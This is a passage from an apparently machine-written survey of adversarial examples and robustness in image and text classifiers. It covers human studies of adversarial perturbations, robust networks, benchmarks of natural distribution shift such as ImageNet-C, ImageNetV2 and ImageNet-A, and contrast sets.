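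Such a perturbation might cause errors just by making the picture less clear. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the amount of distortion the same but has almost no effect on networks. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same data, since the numbers of participants match, and gives the increase in the error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points.

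In another test, people had to choose between two incorrect answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of answers, they chose the targeted one more than half the time, which a loss of clarity alone would not explain.

With unlimited time, the effect on errors is smaller. When about 50 people sorted cats from dogs at their own pace, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the perturbation flipped upside down. They acknowledge that some of this difference may arise because the perturbation hides useful details. Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations generally did not change which object a viewer with more time would see. If so, the correct labels stayed the same, and the perturbations caused real errors in people who saw the images only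 briefly.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In most of the experiments, participants guessed which label a machine had given an image. Many of the images were abstract patterns rather than altered photographs, generated from scratch by a search for images that a network would label confidently. One was an orange-yellow blob that a network labeled a bagel.

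Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed. The table shows both measures.

| Images and answers | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
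| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, 8 to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits with some pixels changed | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
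| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The first measure can make weak agreement look strong. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on one. By this method, 45% of people choosing labels at random would count as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the images.

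Average agreement was still above chance in every experiment, so Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. They took ten of the patterns and gave participants four labels for each. One group of 100 people chose between the machine's label and three random ones, and picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people chose among labels that all suited the picture. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

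The researchers picked those alternatives by eye to be tempting, so 28.5% is not a typical level of agreement. But the network was more than 99% confident in its label when choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, including the tempting ones. People could see features that fitted the machine's label, but the same features also fitted several other labels. With newly generated static-like images, agreement was no better than chance.

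This dispute is mostly about patterns that depict nothing, so it reveals little about small changes to photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known perturbed panda.

### A slight bias with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller perturbations, with ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants compared two perturbed versions of the same photograph instead of naming an object, and both versions stayed on the screen until they chose one. Since both versions showed the same object, only the perturbations could influence the choice.

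| Photograph | The two perturbations | Question | People | Chose the version networks favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | More like a cat / less like a cat | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | about 54% |
| Something else | Towards "cat" / the same one mirrored | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | about 56% |
| Something else | Towards "cat" / towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat (or a truck)? | 389 | about 56% |

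The tests covered other classes besides cats and trucks. In the first test, people might have preferred the sharper picture. The third test rules this out, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question.

The effect was reliable even at 2 levels, half the usual budget for ImageNet, but it was very small. People in the third test chose the predicted picture 52% of the time at that size, compared with 85.3% for a network not used in the search. Participants who classified single images made few errors even at 16 levels. Perturbations within the usual budget can therefore slightly shift people's forced choices between two odd options without changing what they say the object is.

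When people compared perturbations from a convolutional network and a transformer, both with a budget of 16 levels, they more often chose the transformer's as resembling the target class. The transformer's perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's choices were weakly related to how strong those edges were.

### Perturbations from robust networks

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports much larger effects than any of these, produced by attacking adversarially trained networks. The 119 participants saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The perturbations came from versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training and had ℓ2 lengths of up to 30.

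Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people at any of these lengths, but those from a network trained to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3 had a very large effect. At a length of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category, as would be expected from random guessing among nine options. People were not guessing, though, because when the search aimed for a particular category, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Results were much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so haste does not explain the errors.

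Ilyas and colleagues' theory of fragile features may explain why the attacked network matters so much. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 40, the shortest perturbation changes the fragile value 40 times as much as the robust one. If a classifier uses only the robust value, a perturbation has to change that value to fool it. If people also rely on the robust value, the first perturbation barely affects them, while the second changes their answer. Similarly, fooling an adversarially trained network may require changing shapes and textures that people also use.

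People matched robust networks only partly, since they needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network of the same design did. A network trained against perturbations of up to 10 also produced less effective ones than the network trained with a limit of 3, so more adversarial training was not always better.

Gaziv and colleagues describe a length of 30 as small because random noise of that length does not stop people recognising objects, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. It is large by the standards of robustness tests. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about 20 levels and is about five times as long as the longest that the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget allows. The best searches described earlier found median distances below 1, even for an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Nobody can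 search for people's boundaries directly, so they may be closer than 30, but there is no evidence that they are nearly as close as networks' boundaries.

### Robust networks and human categories

Robust networks can respond to some of the same changes as people and still categorize images differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 pictures from an image generator, rather than slightly perturbed photographs. They searched for pictures that one adversarially trained ImageNet network confidently labelled "lion", for example, and another "golden retriever". For each picture, ten people from a group of sixty then chose between the two labels.

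The four networks used in the search matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because two networks disagreed about each picture and every answer agreed with exactly one of them. A network with humanlike categories would still have done much better than the others, but none of the four did.

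A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the networks with higher accuracy under attack agreed more closely with people. Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near its training images, and most of these generated pictures probably lie well outside that area.

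### A predicted limit on CIFAR-10

If attacks on robust networks can change what people see, some benchmark images may no longer match their labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found signs of this on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

They first asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually bring full robustness. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

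L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. For generated images as good as real ones, the fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. With these exponents, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images.

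A second formula converts the loss into accuracy under projected gradient descent:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

With unlimited weights and data, L falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at about 90%. Real generators produce slightly worse images. For the best ones in the study, the lowest possible loss is about 0.56, which limits accuracy to about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the scaling laws to choose more efficient combinations of network size and dataset size. Their network with 79 million weights scored about one percentage point higher under AutoAttack than the previous best, which had 267 million weights and took the same amount of computation to train. Their largest network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7%, a record at the time. They estimated that reaching the human level of about 90% would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

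The plateau lies far beyond the measured range, so its height is uncertain. Another version of the scaling law, which handles image quality differently, has a lowest loss of 0.52, and by the same conversion accuracy would level off at about 87%. Both versions describe one family of networks and one style of training, and a better method could have a higher limit.

### People on the same images

To see whether the remaining errors were due to the networks, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network mislabelled, either under AutoAttack or without it. Three people chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and said how confident they were, then later did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

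The three people were right about 64% of the time on the attacked images, roughly 25 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, looked like a different animal.

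| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Estimate for people | 90.5% | 96.5% |

The 90.5% estimate for people assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Nobody checked this, so the figure is an upper estimate for these three people. If they mislabelled about 11% of the originals, as the figures above imply, ordinary mistakes account for about 3 of the missing 9.5 percentage points. The team classed 7.3% of the images as invalid, somewhat less than the "roughly 10%" in its summary.

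All three raters belonged to the research team and knew CIFAR-10 well. A few clear examples are enough to show that some images within the usual budget lose their labels, so Croce and colleagues' assumption that every image within the budget keeps its label is false for CIFAR-10. But three raters are too few to establish how often this happens for people in general, or whether human accuracy levels off at the same point as the scaling law. The close match between the two figures of about 90% may be a coincidence, since each depends on an untested assumption.

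The 90.5% also doesn't measure human robustness, because the search targeted a network. A search that could target people directly would presumably find more errors. The number of invalid images probably depends on the network too. Perturbations against an ordinary network rarely change what people see, so invalid images may become more common as networks become more robust.

### When the label should change but does not

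A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when the correct label changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They could change the content that determines the class in almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet photograph without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which does not prevent it.

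Adversarial training can make a classifier more likely to keep its prediction when the correct label changes. Suppose an input is a single number, and its correct label changes from A to B at 1. If a classifier must give the label A to everything within 0.3 of a training example at 0.8, it will also label 1.05 as A, although the correct label is B. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that real classifiers trained to withstand perturbations of a limited size were more vulnerable to changes that altered the correct label but not the prediction, even when the changes stayed within that limit.

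Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied the same conflict in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). The conflict is unavoidable if a single perturbation budget is used for every image and some images are closer than that budget to a real change of class. The budget then has to be smaller or vary from image to image.

Standard benchmarks do not account for either kind of mislabelled image. If a perturbation makes a horse look like a dog to most people, the benchmark still counts "horse" as correct and "dog" as wrong. Robust accuracy can therefore be too low for a network that agrees with people and too high for one that misses a real change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) extends the question to large perturbations that leave a network's label unchanged, which earlier experiments with people had not covered.

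### Digits on the boundaries of networks

The experiments so far start with an image and move it across a network's decision boundary. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, instead generated handwritten digits on or near the boundary and asked whether people found them ambiguous too. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and steered each step in one of two ways:

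- Towards a digit to which one network gives equal probabilities of being, say, a 3 or a 7.
- Towards a digit that one network confidently labels 3 and another confidently labels 7.

The diffusion model kept the results looking like handwriting. Without it, images on the boundary are often too noisy for people to recognise.

Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people to label the pictures with any digit from 0 to 9. They excluded 154 who failed attention checks, which left 246 people, 116,715 answers and 19,943 pictures. People disagreed about the digit in more than half of the pictures. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers were one of the two intended digits.

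Wei and colleagues counted a picture as successfully ambiguous if each of the two intended digits received at least 10% of the answers. Each picture received about six answers, so one person choosing the second digit was enough. The 80% therefore includes pictures for which nearly everyone chose the same digit, and these figures do not mean that most pictures were evenly balanced between the two.

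The networks were also poor at predicting which pictures would divide people. For one design, VGG, the original decision boundary led to many ambiguous digits, but the rank correlation between the network's uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.08. After further training on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74.

Networks could also learn some differences between individuals. Further training a network on a participant's own answers improved its predictions for 241 of the 246 participants, by about 5 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues trained networks on the answers of 18 new participants and generated digits meant to make two of them disagree. The share of pictures that split a pair between the two intended digits rose by only about 3 percentage points compared with the earlier pictures. When a pair did split, each person gave the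 answer intended for them about 12 percentage points more often.

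## Natural variation compared with adversarial search

An adversarial search looks for the worst input in a small neighbourhood. In ordinary use, nobody picks inputs to fool the classifier, but fog, a new camera or an unusual pose can change an image far more than an adversarial search allows. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe this as the difference between worst-case and average-case performance. If a classifier fails on one in 10,000 allowed changes to every image, its average accuracy is 99.99% and its worst-case accuracy is zero.

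Natural changes are also much larger than minimal adversarial ones. Brightening a 224 × 224 photograph by a tenth of the pixel range moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 39. Most classifiers handle this change easily, although it is more than 400 times the median distance of 0.09 that the best gradient search found on an ordinary ImageNet network.

Tests of natural variation differ in how far a model's errors determine which inputs count.

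| Test | Source of the images | Role of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Corruptions | Software adds noise, blur or weather to photographs | None |
| New photographs | Researchers repeat the original collection process | None |
| Video frames | Neighbouring frames of real videos | The worst of about 20 frames counts |
| Rotations and shifts | Software moves existing photographs | None, or the worst of up to 775 positions counts |
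| Selected hard photographs | Researchers filter a large pool | Only photographs that fooled a network remain |
| Adversarial search | An algorithm changes pixel values | Errors guide every step |

### Corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions include camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. Models tested on ImageNet-C should not have been trained on these corruptions.

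Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet. For each corruption, it divides the sum of the model's error rates at the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. ResNet-50 did best on brightness changes (57) and worst on blur that imitates frosted glass (89).

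ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet less on corrupted images than on clean ones, where its error rate was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each model's clean error rate from its error rate on corrupted images before comparing the models. By that measure, robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets.

More recent results suggest that robustness improves steadily but slowly with scale. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on ImageNet-C and five other kinds of change, none of which used gradients. Ten times as much training data reduced the rate of successful attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully chosen images did better than others trained on far more images.

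### New photographs of the same classes

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new, unaltered photographs for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The photographs came from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and online workers were again paid to pick out those that showed the right object.

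Accuracy on this set, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

If researchers had tuned their models too closely to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the images.

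An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who agree that it shows the named class. Recht and colleagues matched the selection frequencies of the new photographs to those of the old ones. When they instead took the ten photographs with the highest selection frequency for each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. All the labels were correct in both new sets.

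*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the share who accepted it depended partly on chance. If 60% of all workers would accept an unclear photograph, at least eight out of ten will accept it about one time in six, and it will then be mistaken for a much clearer one. The raw pool from Flickr contained many unclear photographs, so more of these overrated photographs entered the new set than the original.

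Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the new photographs being slightly harder to recognise, rather than from a failure to generalise to new images of the same difficulty.

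Newer models have narrowed the gap somewhat. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it compared the best version with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet 64.3%. In 2022, Google's CoCa scored 86.3% on ImageNet and 80.7% on ImageNetV2.

### Photographs selected for being hard

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that networks get badly wrong. Their test set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that mistakes between classes would be serious. They built it in four steps:

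1. Download a large number of photographs of each class.
2. Delete every photograph that either of two ResNet-50 networks labels correctly in any of ten crops, or to which either gives the right class more than 15% confidence.
3. Limit how often the same confusion, such as "lynx" for a Persian cat, can appear.
4. Choose clear photographs with a single subject by hand.

For dragonflies, 81,413 photographs shrank to 8,925 after the second step and 1,452 after the third. The researchers kept 80.

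A ResNet-50 trained from scratch was 2.17% accurate on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers are at least 90% accurate on normal photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The errors often involved backgrounds and textures. Networks associated snow with shovels, for example, and labelled different pictures of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

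The photographs in ImageNet-A were filtered, not randomly sampled, so the 2.17% score doesn't estimate how a network performs on real photographs in general. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures, and some of the rest may have had wrong tags. Many of the photographs also fooled designs that were not used in the selection, which shows that networks share weaknesses. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and the largest vision transformer in the study scored 28.2%.

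A test made of images that one network misclassified is also easier for later networks than it first appears. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary photographs in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Weaker models scored close to chance, but among the strongest models, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. CLIP reached 77.1% in 2021, while the ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy scored 2.7%. CoCa reached 90.2% in 2022, about the estimated human level. The three collections remain in use, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes them all.

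### Rotations and shifts

Random and worst-case rotations can be compared directly because there are few enough rotations to try systematically. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. Their grid combined 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical positions, giving 775 combinations. The table shows accuracy for networks with standard training.

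| Images | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The same set of changes lowers an ImageNet network's accuracy by 13 percentage points on average and by 45 in the worst case. The failures cluster on certain images. If each random change had an independent 63.4% chance of leaving the answer correct, the network would classify only about 1% of ImageNet photographs correctly under all ten changes tried, but it did so for 47.8%. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers added a black border that kept the whole picture in view, so lost edges do not explain the errors.

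Gradient search works badly here. With 200 steps, it reduced ImageNet accuracy only to 63.1%, no better than a single random change. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the search stops at a nearby peak. With only three numbers to adjust, it has few ways to get past that peak.

Training on random rotations raised the worst-case accuracy on ImageNet by less than three points. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised it to 52.8%, and adding a majority vote over several rotated copies raised it to 56%.

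### Adjacent video frames

Consecutive video frames are the closest natural equivalent of a small perturbation. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos and up to ten frames on either side, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Four reviewers discarded frames that had the wrong label or looked noticeably different from the chosen frame. A video counts as correct only if the classifier is right on every remaining frame. This score has the same form as robust accuracy, with real frames in place of the perturbations allowed by a budget.

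| Network | Video collection | Main frame | Worst frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet-Vid | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on the videos | ImageNet-Vid | 80.8% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | YouTube-BB | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, also trained on the videos | YouTube-BB | 91.4% | 82.0% |

Training on similar videos made the networks much more accurate but left a gap of 9 to 15 points. Video compression could have damaged some frames, so Shankar and colleagues also tested networks trained on noisy, blurred or compressed images, but the accuracy of these networks dropped at least as much.

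These frames were not chosen to cause errors, but the score uses the worst of about 20, so it overstates how often a classifier would be wrong on a random frame. The score is more relevant to a system that has to be right on every frame.

### Noise, fog and frequency

Adversarial training helps with some corruptions and makes others worse. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains much of this pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, while high frequencies carry fine detail that varies from pixel to pixel. Random noise has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do, whereas fog and changes in contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

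Ordinary networks use both coarse patterns and fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy exceeded 30% when only blobs of colour remained and 50% when only fine detail that people can barely see remained. The second result fits the theory that networks learn useful but fragile features.

Adversarial training and training on noise both make a network rely less on fine detail, which leaves it dependent on the low frequencies that fog corrupts. When Yin and colleagues added low-frequency noise to CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network made less than half as many errors as networks trained by either method. With high-frequency noise, it did far worse than they did. These results also fit the finding of Ford and colleagues that a network's error rate in noise roughly predicts its distance to the decision boundary, since adversarial perturbations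 of ordinary networks are relatively high in frequency.

Frequency explains only part of the effect. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have prepared it for fog. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. Fog has a structure that random noise lacks, even when the frequencies match. Training on a varied mixture of image changes worked better and improved robustness to nearly every corruption.

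### Whether adversarial robustness carries over

The next table compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the tests described above. In the ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB rows, the adversarially trained network has a different, larger architecture (ResNeXt-101) than the ordinary one.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strongest loss of contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% |
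| CIFAR-10, random rotation and shift | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10, worst rotation and shift | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Digits, worst rotation and shift | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet-Vid, worst frame | 52.5% | about 41% |
| YouTube-BB, worst frame | 43.8% | 43.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% | 1.7% |

Adversarial training gives no clear advantage in any of these rows. This is partly because it lowers accuracy on normal images, and a model that does worse on those usually does worse on unusual ones too. Taori and colleagues separated robustness from ordinary accuracy with a measure called effective robustness. They used 78 networks with ordinary training to fit a curve that predicts accuracy on a new test set from accuracy on the original one, then measured how far other models lay above it. The straight line given earlier for ImageNetV2 predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet will score 68.6% on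 the new photographs. If it scores 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness on adversarial attacks. Such a link is hard to detect on ImageNetV2, because hardly any model does much better there than its accuracy on the original test set predicts, and much of the drop in accuracy comes from less recognisable photographs. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural test sets.

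The video frames were a partial exception. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid and 4.9 on YouTube-BB, meaning they lost less accuracy than their ordinary accuracy would predict. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on the worst frame than ordinary ones, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively. The benefit was clearer on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Renditions preserve an object's shape but not its usual texture, which may favour networks that ignore fine detail.

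Adversarial training had similarly mixed results in two other studies. In *ObjectCompose* (2024), adversarially trained ResNets became more accurate on backgrounds altered by an attack but less accurate on ordinary background changes. Zimmerli found that adversarial training helped ResNet-50s handle changes in structure but not in colour.

Training on larger and more varied data helped more often than any other method in Taori and colleagues' study, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images lay slightly below the curve. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) tested 55 models that were pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNetV2. CLIP does better when it is not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The amount of data alone cannot explain this, because adding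 more images of the same kind raises accuracy without moving a model off the curve (*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, 2022).

### An audit of vision-language models

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, asked the same question about 22 vision-language models. Their comparison included three standard CLIP models from OpenAI and six that other researchers had trained further to resist small pixel changes. Two of the tests used photographs:

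- ImageNet-A, described above.
- RTA-100, 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a handwritten label with the name of something else.

The adversarially trained versions scored lower than standard CLIP on both ImageNet-A (34.17%) and RTA-100 (31.6%), although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was similar. Jia and colleagues conclude that training against artificial perturbations can make a model more vulnerable to natural hard cases. SigLIP2, a newer model family trained differently, was the most robust overall.

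Even these photographs are not typical of everyday use. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, and people deliberately attached the words shown in RTA-100. Both datasets therefore give stronger evidence about hard cases than about average performance.

The audit's third set consists of images generated from text prompts. Jia and colleagues started with 20 prompts for each of ten animals and used a genetic algorithm to change the wording over eight generations, favouring prompts whose images a classifier mislabelled. One prompt asked for two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. Standard CLIP correctly classified 38.25% of the resulting images. Because this is an adversarial search over descriptions instead of pixels, the score is weak evidence of how often natural images cause errors. To keep the animals recognisable, the search also favoured images that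 CLIP matched to a plain description of the right animal. This is a weak check that the labels are correct, since CLIP is one of the models under test.

### Small edits that should change the answer

People can test a text classifier near the true boundary between labels by making a small edit that changes the correct answer. A robust classifier should then change its prediction, unlike in the synonym attacks described earlier, where its prediction should stay the same.

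Suppose the earlier classifier, which adds up word scores, was trained on many favourable reviews of romantic films, so "romantic" has a high score.

| Review | Word scores | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A romantic comedy that works" | romantic 1.2, comedy 0.3, works 0.4 | 1.9, favourable | Favourable |
| "A romantic comedy that drags" | romantic 1.2, comedy 0.3, drags −0.6 | 0.9, favourable | Unfavourable |

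The classifier gets the first review right partly because of the genre, which is irrelevant to the verdict. The second review reveals this, but an ordinary test set might not, because genre and verdict are usually correlated there too.

In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had online workers rewrite film reviews, changing only what was needed to reverse each review's sentiment. The accuracy of an LSTM trained on the original reviews fell from 79.3% on originals to 55.7% on rewritten ones, and BERT's fell from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training on both versions removed the drop and made classifiers less sensitive to genre.

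In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to the test sets of ten language tasks. Experts on each task, often the people who had built the original data, wrote a few variations of each chosen example to form a contrast set. They did not choose edits based on a model's mistakes, so contrast sets are not adversarial in the way ImageNet-A is. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% on the original test examples to 84.2% on the contrast sets. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, fell from 86.1% to 71.1%. On some tasks the drop was about 25 percentage points.

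Gardner and colleagues also counted how often a model was right on every example in a group. In the table above, the classifier has an accuracy of 50% but gets no complete pair right. BERT scored 77.8% on film reviews by this stricter measure, and RoBERTa scored 59.0% on the questions.

These scores are for models from 2019 and 2020, which much stronger language models have since replaced. Mayne and colleagues instead had newer language models write the edits, and the models rarely found the smallest edit that would change their own answer.

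### Searching among realistic inputs

Some methods combine the two approaches by searching for errors only among inputs that could plausibly occur. They adjust a small set of numbers that a program uses to build the input, instead of changing pixels.

*DeepJanus*, which Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella introduced in 2020, represents a handwritten digit as a set of smooth curves and a road as a line through a few control points. Moving a control point changes the shape of a stroke or the sharpness of a bend. An evolutionary search keeps pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other, so the boundary lies between them. It also favours pairs that differ from those already found, to map many parts of the boundary instead of only the nearest.

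Riccio and Tonella then checked whether the inputs at the boundary were valid. For a system that keeps a simulated car in its lane, these inputs were roads, which they compared with civil engineering guidelines. A well-trained system failed almost only on unrealistic roads, while a poorly trained one also failed on many realistic ones. In this kind of test, whether the system should be able to handle the input it fails on matters more than the distance to the nearest failure.

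Curves and control points do not suit ordinary photographs, so later methods use image generators. *Mimicry*, which Oliver Weißl and colleagues presented in 2024, blends the internal settings that a generator uses for two classes until the classifier scores both classes almost equally. The generator keeps the picture fairly realistic, but a blend of two classes may have no single correct label. Wei and colleagues used the same ambiguity in their digits, which they designed so that people would disagree about the label.

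A validity check has to test both whether the picture is a recognisable member of the domain and whether it still shows the intended class. Riccio and Tonella examined both in 2023, using five test generators, two automatic checkers and 220 people. The automatic checkers accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid, but some of those no longer had the intended label. The checkers agreed with people 78% of the time and performed worse on complex images than on digits.
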